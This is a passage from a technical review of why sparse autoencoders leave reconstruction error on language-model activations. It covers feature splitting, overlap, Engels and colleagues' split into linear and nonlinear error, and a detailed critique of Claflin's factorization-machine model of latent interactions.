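This theory covers the L1 penalty but not TopK or JumpReLU. Dalili and Mahdavi's simulations cover all three. They placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space, added some noise, and trained autoencoders with 256 latents. Each of the five standard designs spread these shapes over tens to hundreds of latents.

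Splitting on this scale uses up latents that could have gone to other features. Michaud and colleagues studied how this affects scaling. As Dalili and Mahdavi summarise their work, an autoencoder may learn far fewer distinct features than its width suggests. With one active latent, the squared error on a d-dimensional feature falls as the number of latents to the power −2/(d − 1). The total weight of undiscovered rare features falls as the width to the power −α. The problem becomes severe if the error falls more slowly than this weight, because nearly all new latents then go to the feature that the dictionary already covers. With α at 0.18, the exponent in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, this would take a feature that evenly fills more than 12 dimensions. In GPT-2, days, months, seasons and years together need 14 dimensions for 90 percent of their variance, though there is no reason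 to expect that they fill them evenly.

A multi-dimensional feature leaves some error on almost every token where it occurs, and the direction of the error changes with the feature's value. Widening the autoencoder reduces this error gradually. On a circle covered by 32 latents, the error vanishes at each latent's direction and peaks halfway to the next, so no linear map of the activation predicts it. Anyone who treats the circle's two coordinates as separate features would find that the error depends on both jointly, and could easily mistake this for interaction even though no MLP layer has combined them.

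Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative autoencoder gives some indication of how much real error comes from multi-dimensional features. It replaces each latent's single direction with a group of directions, keeps the few groups with the largest outputs, and penalises groups for using more dimensions than necessary. If multi-dimensional features caused much of the error, groups should reduce it. On GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 60, groups explained 98.8 percent of the variance and a standard autoencoder explained 99.1 percent, although the groups had half the training data. In a separate comparison with equal data, groups explained 98.9 percent and TopK explained 99.3 percent.

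On Mistral-7B, groups did better, explaining 98.6 percent at an L0 of 80, compared with 96.7 percent at an L0 of 285. However, Dalili and Mahdavi's argument treats a group as one active latent, even though it can carry several numbers. If their L0 also counts each group once, this comparison overstates the groups' advantage.

The benefits for splitting and absorption are clearer. A single group of six directions in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, whereas earlier autoencoders had used 35 latents for days, months and years alone. The average absorbed fraction in GPT-2 fell from 37 to 7 percent. Multi-dimensional features therefore explain much of the splitting and absorption in a dictionary, but the GPT-2 results are little evidence that they explain much of the error.

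### Features that shrink or vanish

An autoencoder can also lose features because their directions overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICLR 2026 paper, derives a closed-form solution under strong assumptions:

- Activations are linear mixtures of more features than dimensions.
- The features are independent, with the same distribution, and each is zero with probability S.
- Directions that overlap form opposite pairs or regular polygons.
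- The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and there are no biases and no sparsity penalty.

By the first theorem, the true feature directions are an optimal dictionary when no features interact. Even with these directions, the encoder gets the feature strengths wrong. Each latent receives its own feature's strength minus a contribution from every overlapping feature, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero.

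In the paper's example of shrinking, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, which is the weakest, and the third is missing. The autoencoder has misrepresented two features, but its reconstruction matches the activation exactly, so there is no error.

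The example of vanishing does leave an error. Three features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 point 120 degrees apart in a plane, which gives an activation of about (0.17, 0.30). Only the first latent is active, with a strength of 0.3. The reconstruction is therefore (0, 0.30), and the error accounts for a quarter of the activation's squared length.

For this triangle, the theorem seems too strong as stated. It permits extra latents, and four of them, pointing both ways along both axes, would reconstruct every activation in the plane without error. The true directions therefore cannot be optimal if they leave any error. The example also shows that extra width can eliminate this error without recovering any of the three features. The recovery of extremely sparse features, mentioned in the previous section, is better supported. There S approaches 1, and the true directions are the only solution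 if there are exactly as many latents as features.

Other training methods may avoid the problem. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues adjust each latent's bias during training to control how often the latent activates, and prove that their method recovers every feature under their statistical model. Their proof is consistent with the closed-form result, which leaves out biases.

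Error from overlap is the hardest of these faults to tell from an interaction. Suppose three very rare features point 120 degrees apart, each with strength 0 or 1, and the autoencoder has three latents with the true directions. When one feature occurs alone, the reconstruction is perfect. When two occur together, each of their latents receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the autoencoder reconstructs only half of the activation. The error is therefore zero for either feature alone and nonzero for the pair, just like the product of the two features' strengths. The pairwise products of the latents predict this error perfectly, which no linear map of the latents can do. Yet the model only added the features together, and the nonlinearity came from the autoencoder's ReLU.

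An overlap of −0.5 is extreme. At −0.1, the error for a pair is only 1 percent of the activation's squared length, although a token with many active features contains many such pairs. Features that occur on a large share of tokens are the most affected, since other features are almost always active on the same tokens. The second difference from the previous section would distinguish this case from a real interaction only if it is computed on the MLP layer's output, where it would be zero, because it would be nonzero on the reconstruction error.

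## How much of the error is a linear function of the activation?

A linear map of the activation can recover the error left by a missing feature that has its own direction, but many of the errors an autoencoder makes on features it has learned are not linear in the activation. Engels and colleagues used this difference to divide the error of 329 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B into a linear and a nonlinear part. They attribute the linear part largely to missing features and the nonlinear part mostly to the autoencoder itself. An interaction between features could end up in either part, so the split is limited as evidence about interactions.

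### Predicting the error from the activation

The autoencoders came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Engels and colleagues ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on a random 150,000 and tested it on the other 97,000. The activations have fewer than 5,000 entries, so there was little risk of overfitting. They scored each regression by R², the share of the target's variance that it explains on the test tokens.

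One regression predicts only the size of the error:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + a₀

Here a is a single direction and a₀ is a constant. Engels and colleagues report an R² between 0.70 and 0.95 for every combination of model, layer, width and L0, although they also describe lower values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. They also tried to predict the size of the error from the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss. These all did worse than the full activation, except for token identity, which did better in the first few layers.

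The other regression predicts the error vector itself:

e ≈ Mx + m₀

where M is a square matrix and m₀ a constant vector. The R², averaged over the entries of the vector, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. It fell as autoencoders became wider, and also as L0 rose.

Why is the size so much easier to predict than the vector? Suppose the error is a sum of missing features with perpendicular directions yᵢ, each either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the features present. The probe a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … gives exactly this number, because each feature that is present contributes sᵢ × sᵢ to a·x. The fit gets worse when strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation between prediction and truth is 0.90. (Engels and colleagues print 0.73, but their own formula gives 0.90.)

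Missing features would therefore explain the high scores, and so would the conjunction from the earlier worked example. Its error, ab e₃, has squared length ab, which is the third coordinate of the activation and so a linear function of it.

In the second regression, M probably does more than correct shrinkage. If an autoencoder set every strength 10 percent too low, its error would be a tenth of the reconstructed part of the activation, and a linear map would predict much of it. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give a value close to 1. The 10 percent is also weak evidence of shrinkage, since a reconstruction that leaves a fifth of the squared length in a perpendicular error is about 11 percent shorter than the activation even without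 shrinkage. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, measured shrinkage directly, as the single factor that would best rescale the reconstructions, and found almost none in the Gemma Scope autoencoders they tested.

### The floor under the nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call Mx + m₀ the linear error and the remainder, e − Mx − m₀, the nonlinear error. To compare autoencoders, they measure the remainder against the variance of the activations:

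nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Mx + m₀)

The nonlinear fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the fraction of the activations' variance that neither the reconstruction nor the best linear prediction of its error explains. If an autoencoder has an FVU of 0.30 and a linear map predicts 60 percent of the variance in its error, the nonlinear FVU is about 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the two layers with the most public autoencoders, nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0, because wider autoencoders left less error but a linear map predicted a smaller share of it. At four other layers, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, though there were too few autoencoders there to be sure. It also fell when L0 rose, even in the middle layers.

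For layer 20 at an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total error with a curve of the kind Gao and colleagues had used for GPT-4:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·W⁻⁰·³¹⁷

where W is the width. They fitted the nonlinear part with a horizontal line at 0.122. The values below come from these two fits, not from individual autoencoders.

| Width | Total FVU | Nonlinear FVU | Linear share of the error |
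|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.122 | 61% |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.122 | 51% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.122 | 44% |
| unlimited | 0.186 | 0.122 | 34% |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes both trends continue, as Engels and colleagues note. The total floor of 0.186 is very close to the floor of about 0.19 calculated from Gao and colleagues' constants for GPT-4 with 50 active latents, but this is probably a coincidence. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, whose values should not be treated as estimates of the same unexplained fraction.

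A low FVU can also occur alongside large errors if a few directions carry most of the variance. If one direction held 80 percent of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructed it perfectly, an FVU of 0.12 would mean that 60 percent of the variance in the other directions was missing. Engels and colleagues average R² over the entries for regressions with many outputs, which helps somewhat, but only when the dominant direction is confined to a few entries.

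Engels and colleagues also measured the error on a sample of 100 individual tokens. As width grew from 16,000 to a million latents, the linear error shrank, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed mostly the same. They then took pairs of layer-20 autoencoders with an L0 of about 60 and predicted the wider one's squared error on each token by multiplying the narrower one's squared error by a constant. The predictions were good, though less so for pairs further apart in width, so most tokens that are hard for a small autoencoder are also hard for a large one. Adding the size of the narrower autoencoder's nonlinear error improved the predictions slightly, cutting the unexplained variance by up to 5 percent.

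### Dense, introduced and absent

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that only some of what an activation contains is a sparse sum of features:

x = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ + D(x)

Each feature has a direction yᵢ and a strength wᵢ, and most of the strengths are zero on any one token. The dense component D(x) is everything else, which could be Gaussian noise, nonlinear features or anything that does not fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

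An autoencoder with m latents learns the m most common features, but only approximately, with strengths ŵᵢ and directions ŷᵢ. Subtracting its reconstruction from the activation gives

e = D(x) + Σᵢ₌₁..ₘ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) + Σᵢ₌ₘ₊₁..ₙ wᵢyᵢ

The first sum is the introduced error and the second is the contribution of the absent features. Only the second shrinks as m grows, so total error levels off at the dense component plus the introduced error. If a linear map recovers the dense component and the absent features but none of the introduced error, the nonlinear floor equals the introduced error. Under that assumption, introduced error accounts for about 12 percent of the variance at layer 20, and the dense component, which is the difference between the total and nonlinear floors, accounts for about 6 percent.

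The calculation assumes that no linear map predicts any of the introduced error, and that the dense component and the absent features occupy a subspace perpendicular to all the learned features. The second assumption can hold only roughly, since 16,000 directions in a space of fewer than 5,000 dimensions would normally leave no perpendicular subspace. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that without such a subspace, the nonlinear error is only an upper bound on introduced error.

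Independent evidence suggests that the residual stream has a dense component, though not quite of the kind assumed in the model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Removing the subspace that these latents use and retraining produced an autoencoder with far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents had no comparable effect, and longer training did not eliminate dense latents. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues placed a linear bottleneck of only 24 dimensions beside the autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the two layers with a flat nonlinear floor. This cut the number of dense latents by up to 84 percent. The component that the bottleneck absorbed is not noise, since removing it multiplied the language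 model's next-token loss by 7.5.

So at least part of the dense component is low-dimensional and a linear function of the activation, and ordinary autoencoders do use latents to represent it. But these experiments concern latents and the model's loss, so they don't show how much of the linear error is dense.

Work that doesn't assume nonlinear features also supports introduced error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that autoencoders trained at the wrong L0 learn incorrect features, even when the features are linear and only simply correlated. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the best possible dictionary must satisfy. Under these conditions, a feature can stay in the error if it varies widely while each learned latent is off. But a feature that occurs only with a learned one, as "labrador" does with "dog", must partly mix into the learned latent's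 direction, which is the same tilt that Chanin and colleagues found in training. Such a feature cannot be purely absent, because leaving it out also distorts a learned feature.

A sparse autoencoder can learn wrong directions and still have no reconstruction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction. Infinitely many TopK autoencoders with at least two active latents reconstruct such activations perfectly, and some pairs of these autoencoders have directions almost perpendicular to each other's. The introduced error therefore measures only the mistakes that do not cancel in the sum.

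### A check with known ingredients

In a real activation nobody knows which part is dense and which is introduced. Engels and colleagues therefore built artificial activations for which they did. They took the reconstructions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder (layer 20, 16,000 latents, L0 of about 68) and treated them as new activations x′. These are sparse sums of known directions, presumably distributed much like real features. They then passed x′ back through the same autoencoder and made three changes:

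- switching off some of its latents, to create absent features
- adding Gaussian noise to x′, to imitate a dense component
- adding Gaussian noise to the autoencoder's output, to imitate introduced error

Estimating both components from the two floors worked well. The estimated dense component correlated with the noise added to x′ at 0.98, and the estimated introduced error correlated with the noise added to the output at 0.90. The cross-correlations were low, at 0.14 between the input noise and the estimated introduced error and 0.10 between the output noise and the estimated dense component.

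The check is easier to pass than the real task because the noise added to the output is independent of x′. No linear map of x′ can predict that noise, so the first assumption holds by design. Real introduced error depends on the activation, and part of it may be a linear function of the activation. The artificial activations also contain no interactions, so the check can't show where one would appear.

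A second simulation by Engels and colleagues did not give the expected result. They generated 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with frequencies following a power law, and summed about 100 of them to make each activation. They imitated an autoencoder by leaving out some of the directions. Because the simulation had no noise, the reconstruction and the linear prediction together should have explained all the variance. But the variance explained followed a parabola, dipping when they left out an intermediate number of directions. They suggest this happened because random vectors lack the structure of real ones.

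Simple arithmetic accounts for the parabola. Suppose that the included and omitted features are uncorrelated and spread evenly over all dimensions, and that the omitted ones carry a share ρ of the variance. No direction then belongs more to the omitted features than to the others, so the best linear map can do no better than multiply the whole activation by ρ. The variance it fails to explain is

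ρ(1 − ρ)

which is zero when ρ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 halfway between. All of this nonlinear error comes from missing features, because the simulation contains no introduced error and no interaction. The power law makes the result only approximate.

If missing features were completely mixed with the learned ones, the formula, with ρ set to the fitted total FVU, would give a nonlinear FVU of 0.21 at 16,000 latents and 0.17 at a million. The measured value is about 0.12 at both widths, so it is lower than predicted and doesn't fall with width. Real missing features must therefore be less thoroughly mixed with the learned ones, though a milder overlap could still produce a good part of the 0.12. The formula also implies that a linear map predicts a share ρ of the error, so this share falls as the autoencoder improves. Engels and colleagues saw this trend with both width and L0, and it can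 occur without any introduced error.

### Do the two parts differ in kind?

If the linear error is mostly missing features and the nonlinear error is mostly something else, the two should behave differently. Engels and colleagues repeated the size regression on each part. The squared length of the activation was almost perfectly predictable, which fits the idea that activations are sums of many single directions. The size of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than that of the linear error. They conclude that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of linear features. That conclusion is too strong if features overlap, because overlap makes individual features hard to read from the activation and the size of any error made of them harder to predict.

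They also trained two new autoencoders, one on the linear part and one on the nonlinear part of the error left by a layer-20 autoencoder with 16,000 latents. The two parts were about equal in size, and each new autoencoder was trained on about 100 million tokens. The one trained on nonlinear error had a final FVU of about 0.59, against 0.54 for the one trained on linear error. To compare how interpretable the new latents were, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from examples and then predict from the explanation alone where the latent would be active. Over 1,000 random latents from each autoencoder, the latents from the one trained on linear error scored about five percentage points higher.

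The differences go in the direction Engels and colleagues expected, but they are small. A sparse sum of directions explained 41 percent of the nonlinear error and 46 percent of the linear error. The gap would probably be much wider if the nonlinear error were fundamentally unlike a sum of features. Without a comparison on random vectors of the same size, it is also hard to tell how much of the 41 percent reflects real structure. Both parts of the error also raise the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

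Changing the training text gives better evidence that the linear part contains missing features. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, so that the latents would not have to cover other subjects. They compared these with Gemma Scope at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using the same three measurements as Engels and colleagues. The medical autoencoders explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more variance, and a linear map predicted the size and direction of their error less well. We would expect this if much of the linear error consisted of specialised features that a general dictionary had no room for.

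The third result from O'Neill and colleagues is harder to interpret, because they describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller for the medical autoencoders even though nonlinear FVU was higher. Nonlinear FVU is measured relative to the variance of the activations, not the total error, so a smaller total error can't explain the higher value. Differences in L0 may be responsible, since nonlinear FVU depends on L0 and the medical autoencoders ranged from about 20 to 650 active latents. Short training could also have left more introduced error. In either case, the amount of nonlinear error at this layer is not a fixed property of the model's activations.

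### A better encoder barely changes the nonlinear error

If the nonlinear error comes from the autoencoder, the encoder is an obvious possible source. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, which keeps the trained dictionary fixed and builds the reconstruction in steps, each time adding a direction that fits the remaining error and readjusting the strengths. They allowed it as many active latents per token as the original encoder had used.

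Gradient pursuit reduced total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed nonlinear FVU. In the layer 20 fits, the nonlinear floor fell from 0.122 to 0.117. Engels and colleagues attribute the remaining nonlinear error to the dictionary and the limit on active latents, and they suggest that pursuit mostly corrected easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

This result casts doubt on their estimate of the dense component. The fitted floor for total error fell from 0.186 to 0.136, and the gap between the two floors shrank from 0.064 to 0.019. A dense component is a property of the activations, so it should not shrink when only the encoder changes. Either the extrapolation to unlimited width is unreliable, or much of what looked dense was introduced error that a linear map could predict, contrary to the first assumption of the three-part model.

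The limit on active latents can produce nonlinear error by itself. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only one latent per token, and two features that no layer has combined lie on separate axes, e₁ and e₂. The first has strength 1 when present, and the second has strength 1.5. The autoencoder reconstructs either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, it keeps the second and drops the first. The error is therefore ab e₁, where a and b are 1 when the first and second features are present and 0 otherwise. If each feature is independently present on 10 percent of tokens, the best linear map of the activation explains only 18 percent of this error. Gradient pursuit could not remove the error without using a second latent, but raising L0 would. This matches both findings for real autoencoders, whose nonlinear error barely responds to pursuit and falls when L0 rises. It would also explain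 why nonlinear error stays flat as the dictionary widens at fixed L0, since the limit on active latents does not change.

### Where an interaction would be counted

Competition between two latents leaves the same product, ab, in the error as the conjunction in the worked example, but the linear test counts the conjunction as linear error and most of the error from competition as nonlinear. This is because when the autoencoder creates the product by dropping a latent, the activation has no coordinate that contains ab. The clearest kind of interaction, the conjunction, would therefore appear in the linear part of the error.

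The three-part model also has no separate term for interactions. A conjunction with its own direction counts as another absent feature. A combination without its own direction would have to go into the dense component, which Engels and colleagues say may include nonlinear features. None of their tests compares the error with products of features.

Interactions could still contribute to the nonlinear error if there are as many weak pair terms as in the earlier estimate. These terms would overlap heavily with the learned features and with one another, so a linear map would miss part of them for the same reason that it missed part of the omitted random vectors. Wider dictionaries would barely reduce the error from these terms, so the nonlinear error would stay nearly constant as dictionary width increased. A fixed limit on active latents would produce the same pattern.

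The results for individual tokens do not distinguish between these explanations either. A token with many active features would exceed the limit on active latents at every width, and it would also contain the most feature pairs. Raising L0 should reduce the nonlinear error under both explanations, either by keeping more of the learned features or by freeing latents to represent some of the more common pairs.

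## Does modelling interactions between latents explain the error?

Engels and colleagues predicted the error from the activation, so their regressions cannot show whether products of latents would predict it. Claflin tested this on the language model OpenLLaMA-3B by adding a model of how latents combine. This cut the reconstruction error by 23 percent when he trained it after the autoencoder and by 41 percent when he trained the two together. His result is the most direct case for the interaction account, but most of the gain seems to come from a component that computes a weighted sum of the latents, as an ordinary decoder already does.

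### Identity and integration

Claflin's dual encoding hypothesis distinguishes the feature identity space, which records which concepts are present, from the feature integration space, which records how they combine. He believes sparse autoencoders capture only the first well. He suggests that a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may compute something about their relationship, such as "fashionable", whereas "late" with "meeting" would give "problematic". The usual view is that such a neuron stores two unrelated features because the network is short of room.

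He distinguishes this from co-occurrence. "Fire" and "hearth" often appear together, which we could find by simple counting. He claims that the model computes something from the pair, such as warmth, that neither word gives alone. An autoencoder that captures only identities should then leave these results in its error, and a model given the active latents should be able to predict them.

"Integration" is broader than interaction because it includes weighted sums of latents as well as products. A weighted sum contains no interaction, since its second difference is zero, although Claflin calls one component the "linear interaction component" in the 2025 version of the paper. The figures of 23 and 41 percent count sums and products together.

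### How the pairwise model works

Claflin ran the model on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and took activations from layer 16, in the middle of the model. He trained a TopK autoencoder with 50,000 latents, then trained a second model on 5 million tokens to predict the autoencoder's error from the strengths of its latents, z₁ to zₙ.

The second model is a neural factorization machine, a design that He and Chua, in *Neural Factorization Machines for Sparse Predictive Analytics*, proposed for web applications. The inputs there are long lists of mostly zeros, such as one entry for every user ID, and the prediction depends on which entries occur together. The machine has a linear part and a nonlinear part. The linear part is

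c + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ

where c is a constant vector and each latent has its own learned vector wᵢ, as long as the activation.

The nonlinear part has to cover every pair of latents, and there are too many pairs for each to have its own weights. The machine therefore gives each latent a short vector vᵢ, with 300 entries in this case, and represents a pair by multiplying the two short vectors entry by entry. The sum over all pairs then follows from squaring a single sum. For any one of the 300 entries,

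(Σᵢ vᵢzᵢ)² = Σᵢ (vᵢzᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢzᵢ)(vⱼzⱼ)

because the square contains each latent times itself once and each pair twice. Rearranging gives

Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢzᵢ)(vⱼzⱼ) = ½ [(Σᵢ vᵢzᵢ)² − Σᵢ (vᵢzᵢ)²]

The right-hand side needs only one pass over the active latents. With 250 of them active, it replaces 31,125 separate products. A small network with a ReLU then predicts the error from the 300 results.

The formula in both versions of the paper lacks the square brackets:

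½ (Σᵢ vᵢzᵢ)² − Σᵢ (vᵢzᵢ)²

In the printed formula, the ½ applies only to the first term, so the result is the sum over pairs minus half the sum of the latents' squares. For two latents with strengths 2 and 3, and both values of v equal to 1, the correct formula gives ½(25 − 13) = 6, the product of the strengths, while the printed one gives 12.5 − 13 = −0.5. If the second latent is off, the correct formula gives 0 and the printed one gives −2.

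This may be only a typo. But if the code follows the printed formula, the nonlinear part can respond to a single latent. It could then reduce the error without using any pair of latents, by correcting a latent whose strength is wrong at high values.

### The linear part is a second decoder

When Claflin trained the factorization machine after the autoencoder, the error on held-out text fell 23.4 percent, from 0.367 to 0.281. The reduction on the training text was almost the same, so overfitting does not explain it. He attributes 95.5 percent of the correction to the linear part and 4.5 percent to the nonlinear part.

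The linear part reads the same latents as the autoencoder's decoder and, like the decoder, multiplies each strength by a fixed vector. Adding its output to the reconstruction gives

b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + c + Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ = (b + c) + Σᵢ zᵢ(dᵢ + wᵢ)

This is an ordinary decoder with directions dᵢ + wᵢ and constant b + c, so a plain sparse autoencoder could do everything the linear part does with the same latents and the same L0. The linear gain is evidence that the original directions were not the best ones for these strengths, and it has no bearing on whether features interact.

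The parameter counts confirm that the linear part is as large as a decoder. Activations in OpenLLaMA-3B have 3,200 entries, so one vector for each of 50,000 latents takes 160 million parameters. That is 32.3 percent of the 496 million parameters in the joint architecture, the same share that Claflin gives for his integration components, so his figure covers only the linear part. The encoder and the decoder take another 160 million each, and the short vectors take 15 million. A small network that maps 300 numbers to 300 and then to 3,200 would add about 1 million, for a total of 496 million.

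A linear map of the latents can improve a trained decoder only if the decoder has not reached the least possible squared error for its latents. At that minimum, no small change to any direction dᵢ reduces the squared error, so the average of zᵢe is zero for every latent. The constant b also makes the average of e zero. The error e is then uncorrelated with every latent, and its best linear prediction from them is zero. A large linear gain therefore means that the decoder was far from its best fit.

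The settings of the experiment could easily have caused this. The starting error of 0.367 is for an autoencoder that Claflin limited to its 250 most active latents. If he imposed this limit after training with more latents active, the decoder's directions no longer suited the strengths the decoder received. Suppose that features a and b both have strength 1 when they occur, and that b occurs on half of the tokens that contain a and on no others. An autoencoder with a latent for each reconstructs both perfectly. If the limit always removes the latent for b, the error on tokens with a is b e₂, with a mean squared length of 0.5. The linear part can add 0.5e₂ to the direction of the first latent, which halves the error to 0.25 even though no layer has combined a and b.

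### Three different baselines

The paper contains three error figures for a plain autoencoder with 50,000 latents. They appear to be on the FVU scale, because Claflin reports an error of 0.136 and an explained variance of 86.4 percent for the first autoencoder, and these add up to 1.

| Experiment | Active latents | Error of the plain autoencoder | Error with the added parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autoencoder | not stated | 0.136 | – |
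| Sequential training | 250 | 0.367 | 0.281 |
| Joint training | 1,024 in the joint model, not stated for the baseline | 0.275 | 0.162 |

The first autoencoder, a plain one, has a lower error than either of the combined models. If it also used 1,024 active latents, it did better than the joint architecture, and the 41 percent improvement reflects a weak baseline. If it used many more, its error is not comparable with theirs. Even 1,024 active latents is a lot for activations with 3,200 entries.

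In joint training, Claflin optimised the autoencoder and both parts of the factorization machine together to minimise the squared error of their combined output. This is close to the approach of Koromilas and colleagues, who build products of latents into the decoder. The linear part still gives the architecture no new abilities, but it can change how quickly the decoder learns. Because dᵢ and wᵢ enter the output in the same way, they receive the same gradient. Claflin used Adam, whose steps depend mainly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. The two vectors therefore take roughly equal steps, and their sum moves about twice as far as a single direction would, which in effect doubles the decoder's learning rate.

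This matters most in a short training run. Claflin used 5 million tokens, a twentieth of what Engels and colleagues used for each autoencoder trained on the error. His batches held 64 sequences of 50 tokens, so one pass over the training text takes about 1,400 steps. A plain autoencoder with a higher learning rate or a longer run might close much of the gap. He reports no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 41 percent comes from faster learning.

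Joint training also changed the lengths of the latents' weight vectors. The squared lengths formed one group around 0.4 in the plain autoencoder, but two groups, around 0.05 and 0.37, in the joint model. Latents in the shorter group made 82.8 percent of their contribution, by weight, through the added parts, compared with 71.3 percent for the longer group. Across all latents, this share had a correlation of −0.987 with squared length. Claflin takes this as a sign that the network separates identity from integration when the architecture allows it.

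A simpler explanation is that only the sum dᵢ + wᵢ affects the output, so training can shift any amount from one vector to the other without changing the reconstruction. A latent with a short vector in the autoencoder may just have a long one in the linear part. The correlation is also partly arithmetic, because the share of a latent's weight that lies in the added parts automatically falls as its weight in the autoencoder rises, whatever the latent represents.

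### What the products contribute

If the linear part is a second decoder, only the nonlinear part can provide evidence of interaction. Its 4.5 percent share of the sequential correction comes from two numbers, 0.2773 for the linear part and 0.0130 for the nonlinear part. These add up to 0.290, more than three times the total reduction in error of 0.086, so they can't be amounts of error removed. They are probably the typical sizes of the two outputs, since Claflin calls them magnitudes in one place.

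If two corrections are uncorrelated and each fits the error as well as possible, each reduces the squared error in proportion to the square of its own size. The nonlinear part would then account for about 0.2 percent of the reduction rather than 4.5 percent. The square of 0.2773 is 0.077, which is reasonably close to the reported reduction of 0.086 and supports this reading.

The effect on the language model's predictions allows a cleaner comparison. Following a test from Gurnee (2024), *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Claflin replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence. For the joint model, he also measured cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. The table lists the improvement from each part.

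| Measure | Linear part only | Nonlinear part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, sequential | 29.8% | 0.9% | 29.8% |
| KL divergence, joint | 50.9% | 8.6% | 51.9% |
| Cross-entropy loss, joint | 25.7% | 4.2% | 26.2% |

The nonlinear part added nothing measurable beyond the linear part in the sequential model. In the joint model, it added 1.0 percentage point on KL divergence and 0.5 on cross-entropy. Claflin reports very large test statistics, including t = 1,375.8 for the 0.9 percent effect. But with 17.8 million measurements, almost any effect would be statistically significant.

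The nonlinear part explains more of the error when used alone because products of latents can approximate single latents. If latent b is active at about the same strength on most tokens, its product with latent a is nearly proportional to a. Without the linear part, the products can explain some of the error that the linear part would have explained. The 8.6 percent is therefore higher than the share that only products can explain.

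The linear figure for the joint model may also be too high. If the baseline was the joint model with both added parts removed, its decoder lacked the wᵢ it was trained with, so restoring them would help a lot.

Claflin emphasises that the nonlinear part is efficient, since it uses 3 percent of the parameters and, by his figures, achieves 16.5 percent of the total improvement on its own. The 16.5 percent seems to be 8.6 divided by 51.9, so it concerns KL divergence and includes gains that the linear part also provides. The extra 1.0 point alone is about 2 percent of the total. The same number of parameters would allow about 2,500 more latents in a plain autoencoder, and he does not report whether those would have helped more.

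Claflin's March 2026 version, published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, is more cautious than the 2025 version. In it, he acknowledges that the linear gains largely overlap with the nonlinear ones and says this may mean most feature computation is lower-order. He also says the factorization machine mixes combinations of two, three and more latents in one small dense space, and that other designs might separate them.

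These limits mean that a small gain from products is weak evidence that interactions are rare. All the pairs have to share 300 numbers. Each pair also has little training data, since at the rate estimated earlier, two given features would occur together only about five times in 5 million tokens. The machine could learn such pairs only if many of them followed the same rule.

A larger gain would not have settled the question either, because products of latents can also predict error that comes from a missing feature or from interference in the encoder, as the earlier examples of New York City and of three overlapping features showed. To rule out the simplest alternative, one could freeze the latents, refit the decoder by least squares and only then add the products. Any error the products then explained would at least be error that no decoder could reconstruct from those latents.

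### A second autoencoder on the error

Claflin also argues against the missing-feature account. He trained a second sparse autoencoder directly on the error to compare it with the factorization machine. His description of the result is ambiguous, but he seems to mean that the second autoencoder brought no significant improvement.

By contrast, Gadgil and colleagues' boosted autoencoders recovered most of the error, and the ones that Engels and colleagues trained on the error recovered over 40 percent of it. Claflin doesn't report the second autoencoder's size, L0 or amount of training, so it may have been too small, too sparse or trained too briefly. If limiting the first autoencoder to 250 latents caused much of the error, then the error contained many directions that the first autoencoder had already learned, and a second one that failed to recover them was probably undertrained.

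### The factorial test

To look for interactions in the model's behaviour, Claflin trained another sparse autoencoder, with 7,500 units, on the vectors of 300 numbers just before the ReLU in the nonlinear part. He wanted each unit to represent one recognisable way of combining latents. He then used sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, that were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. One latent of the original autoencoder responded most strongly to emotion and another to formality.

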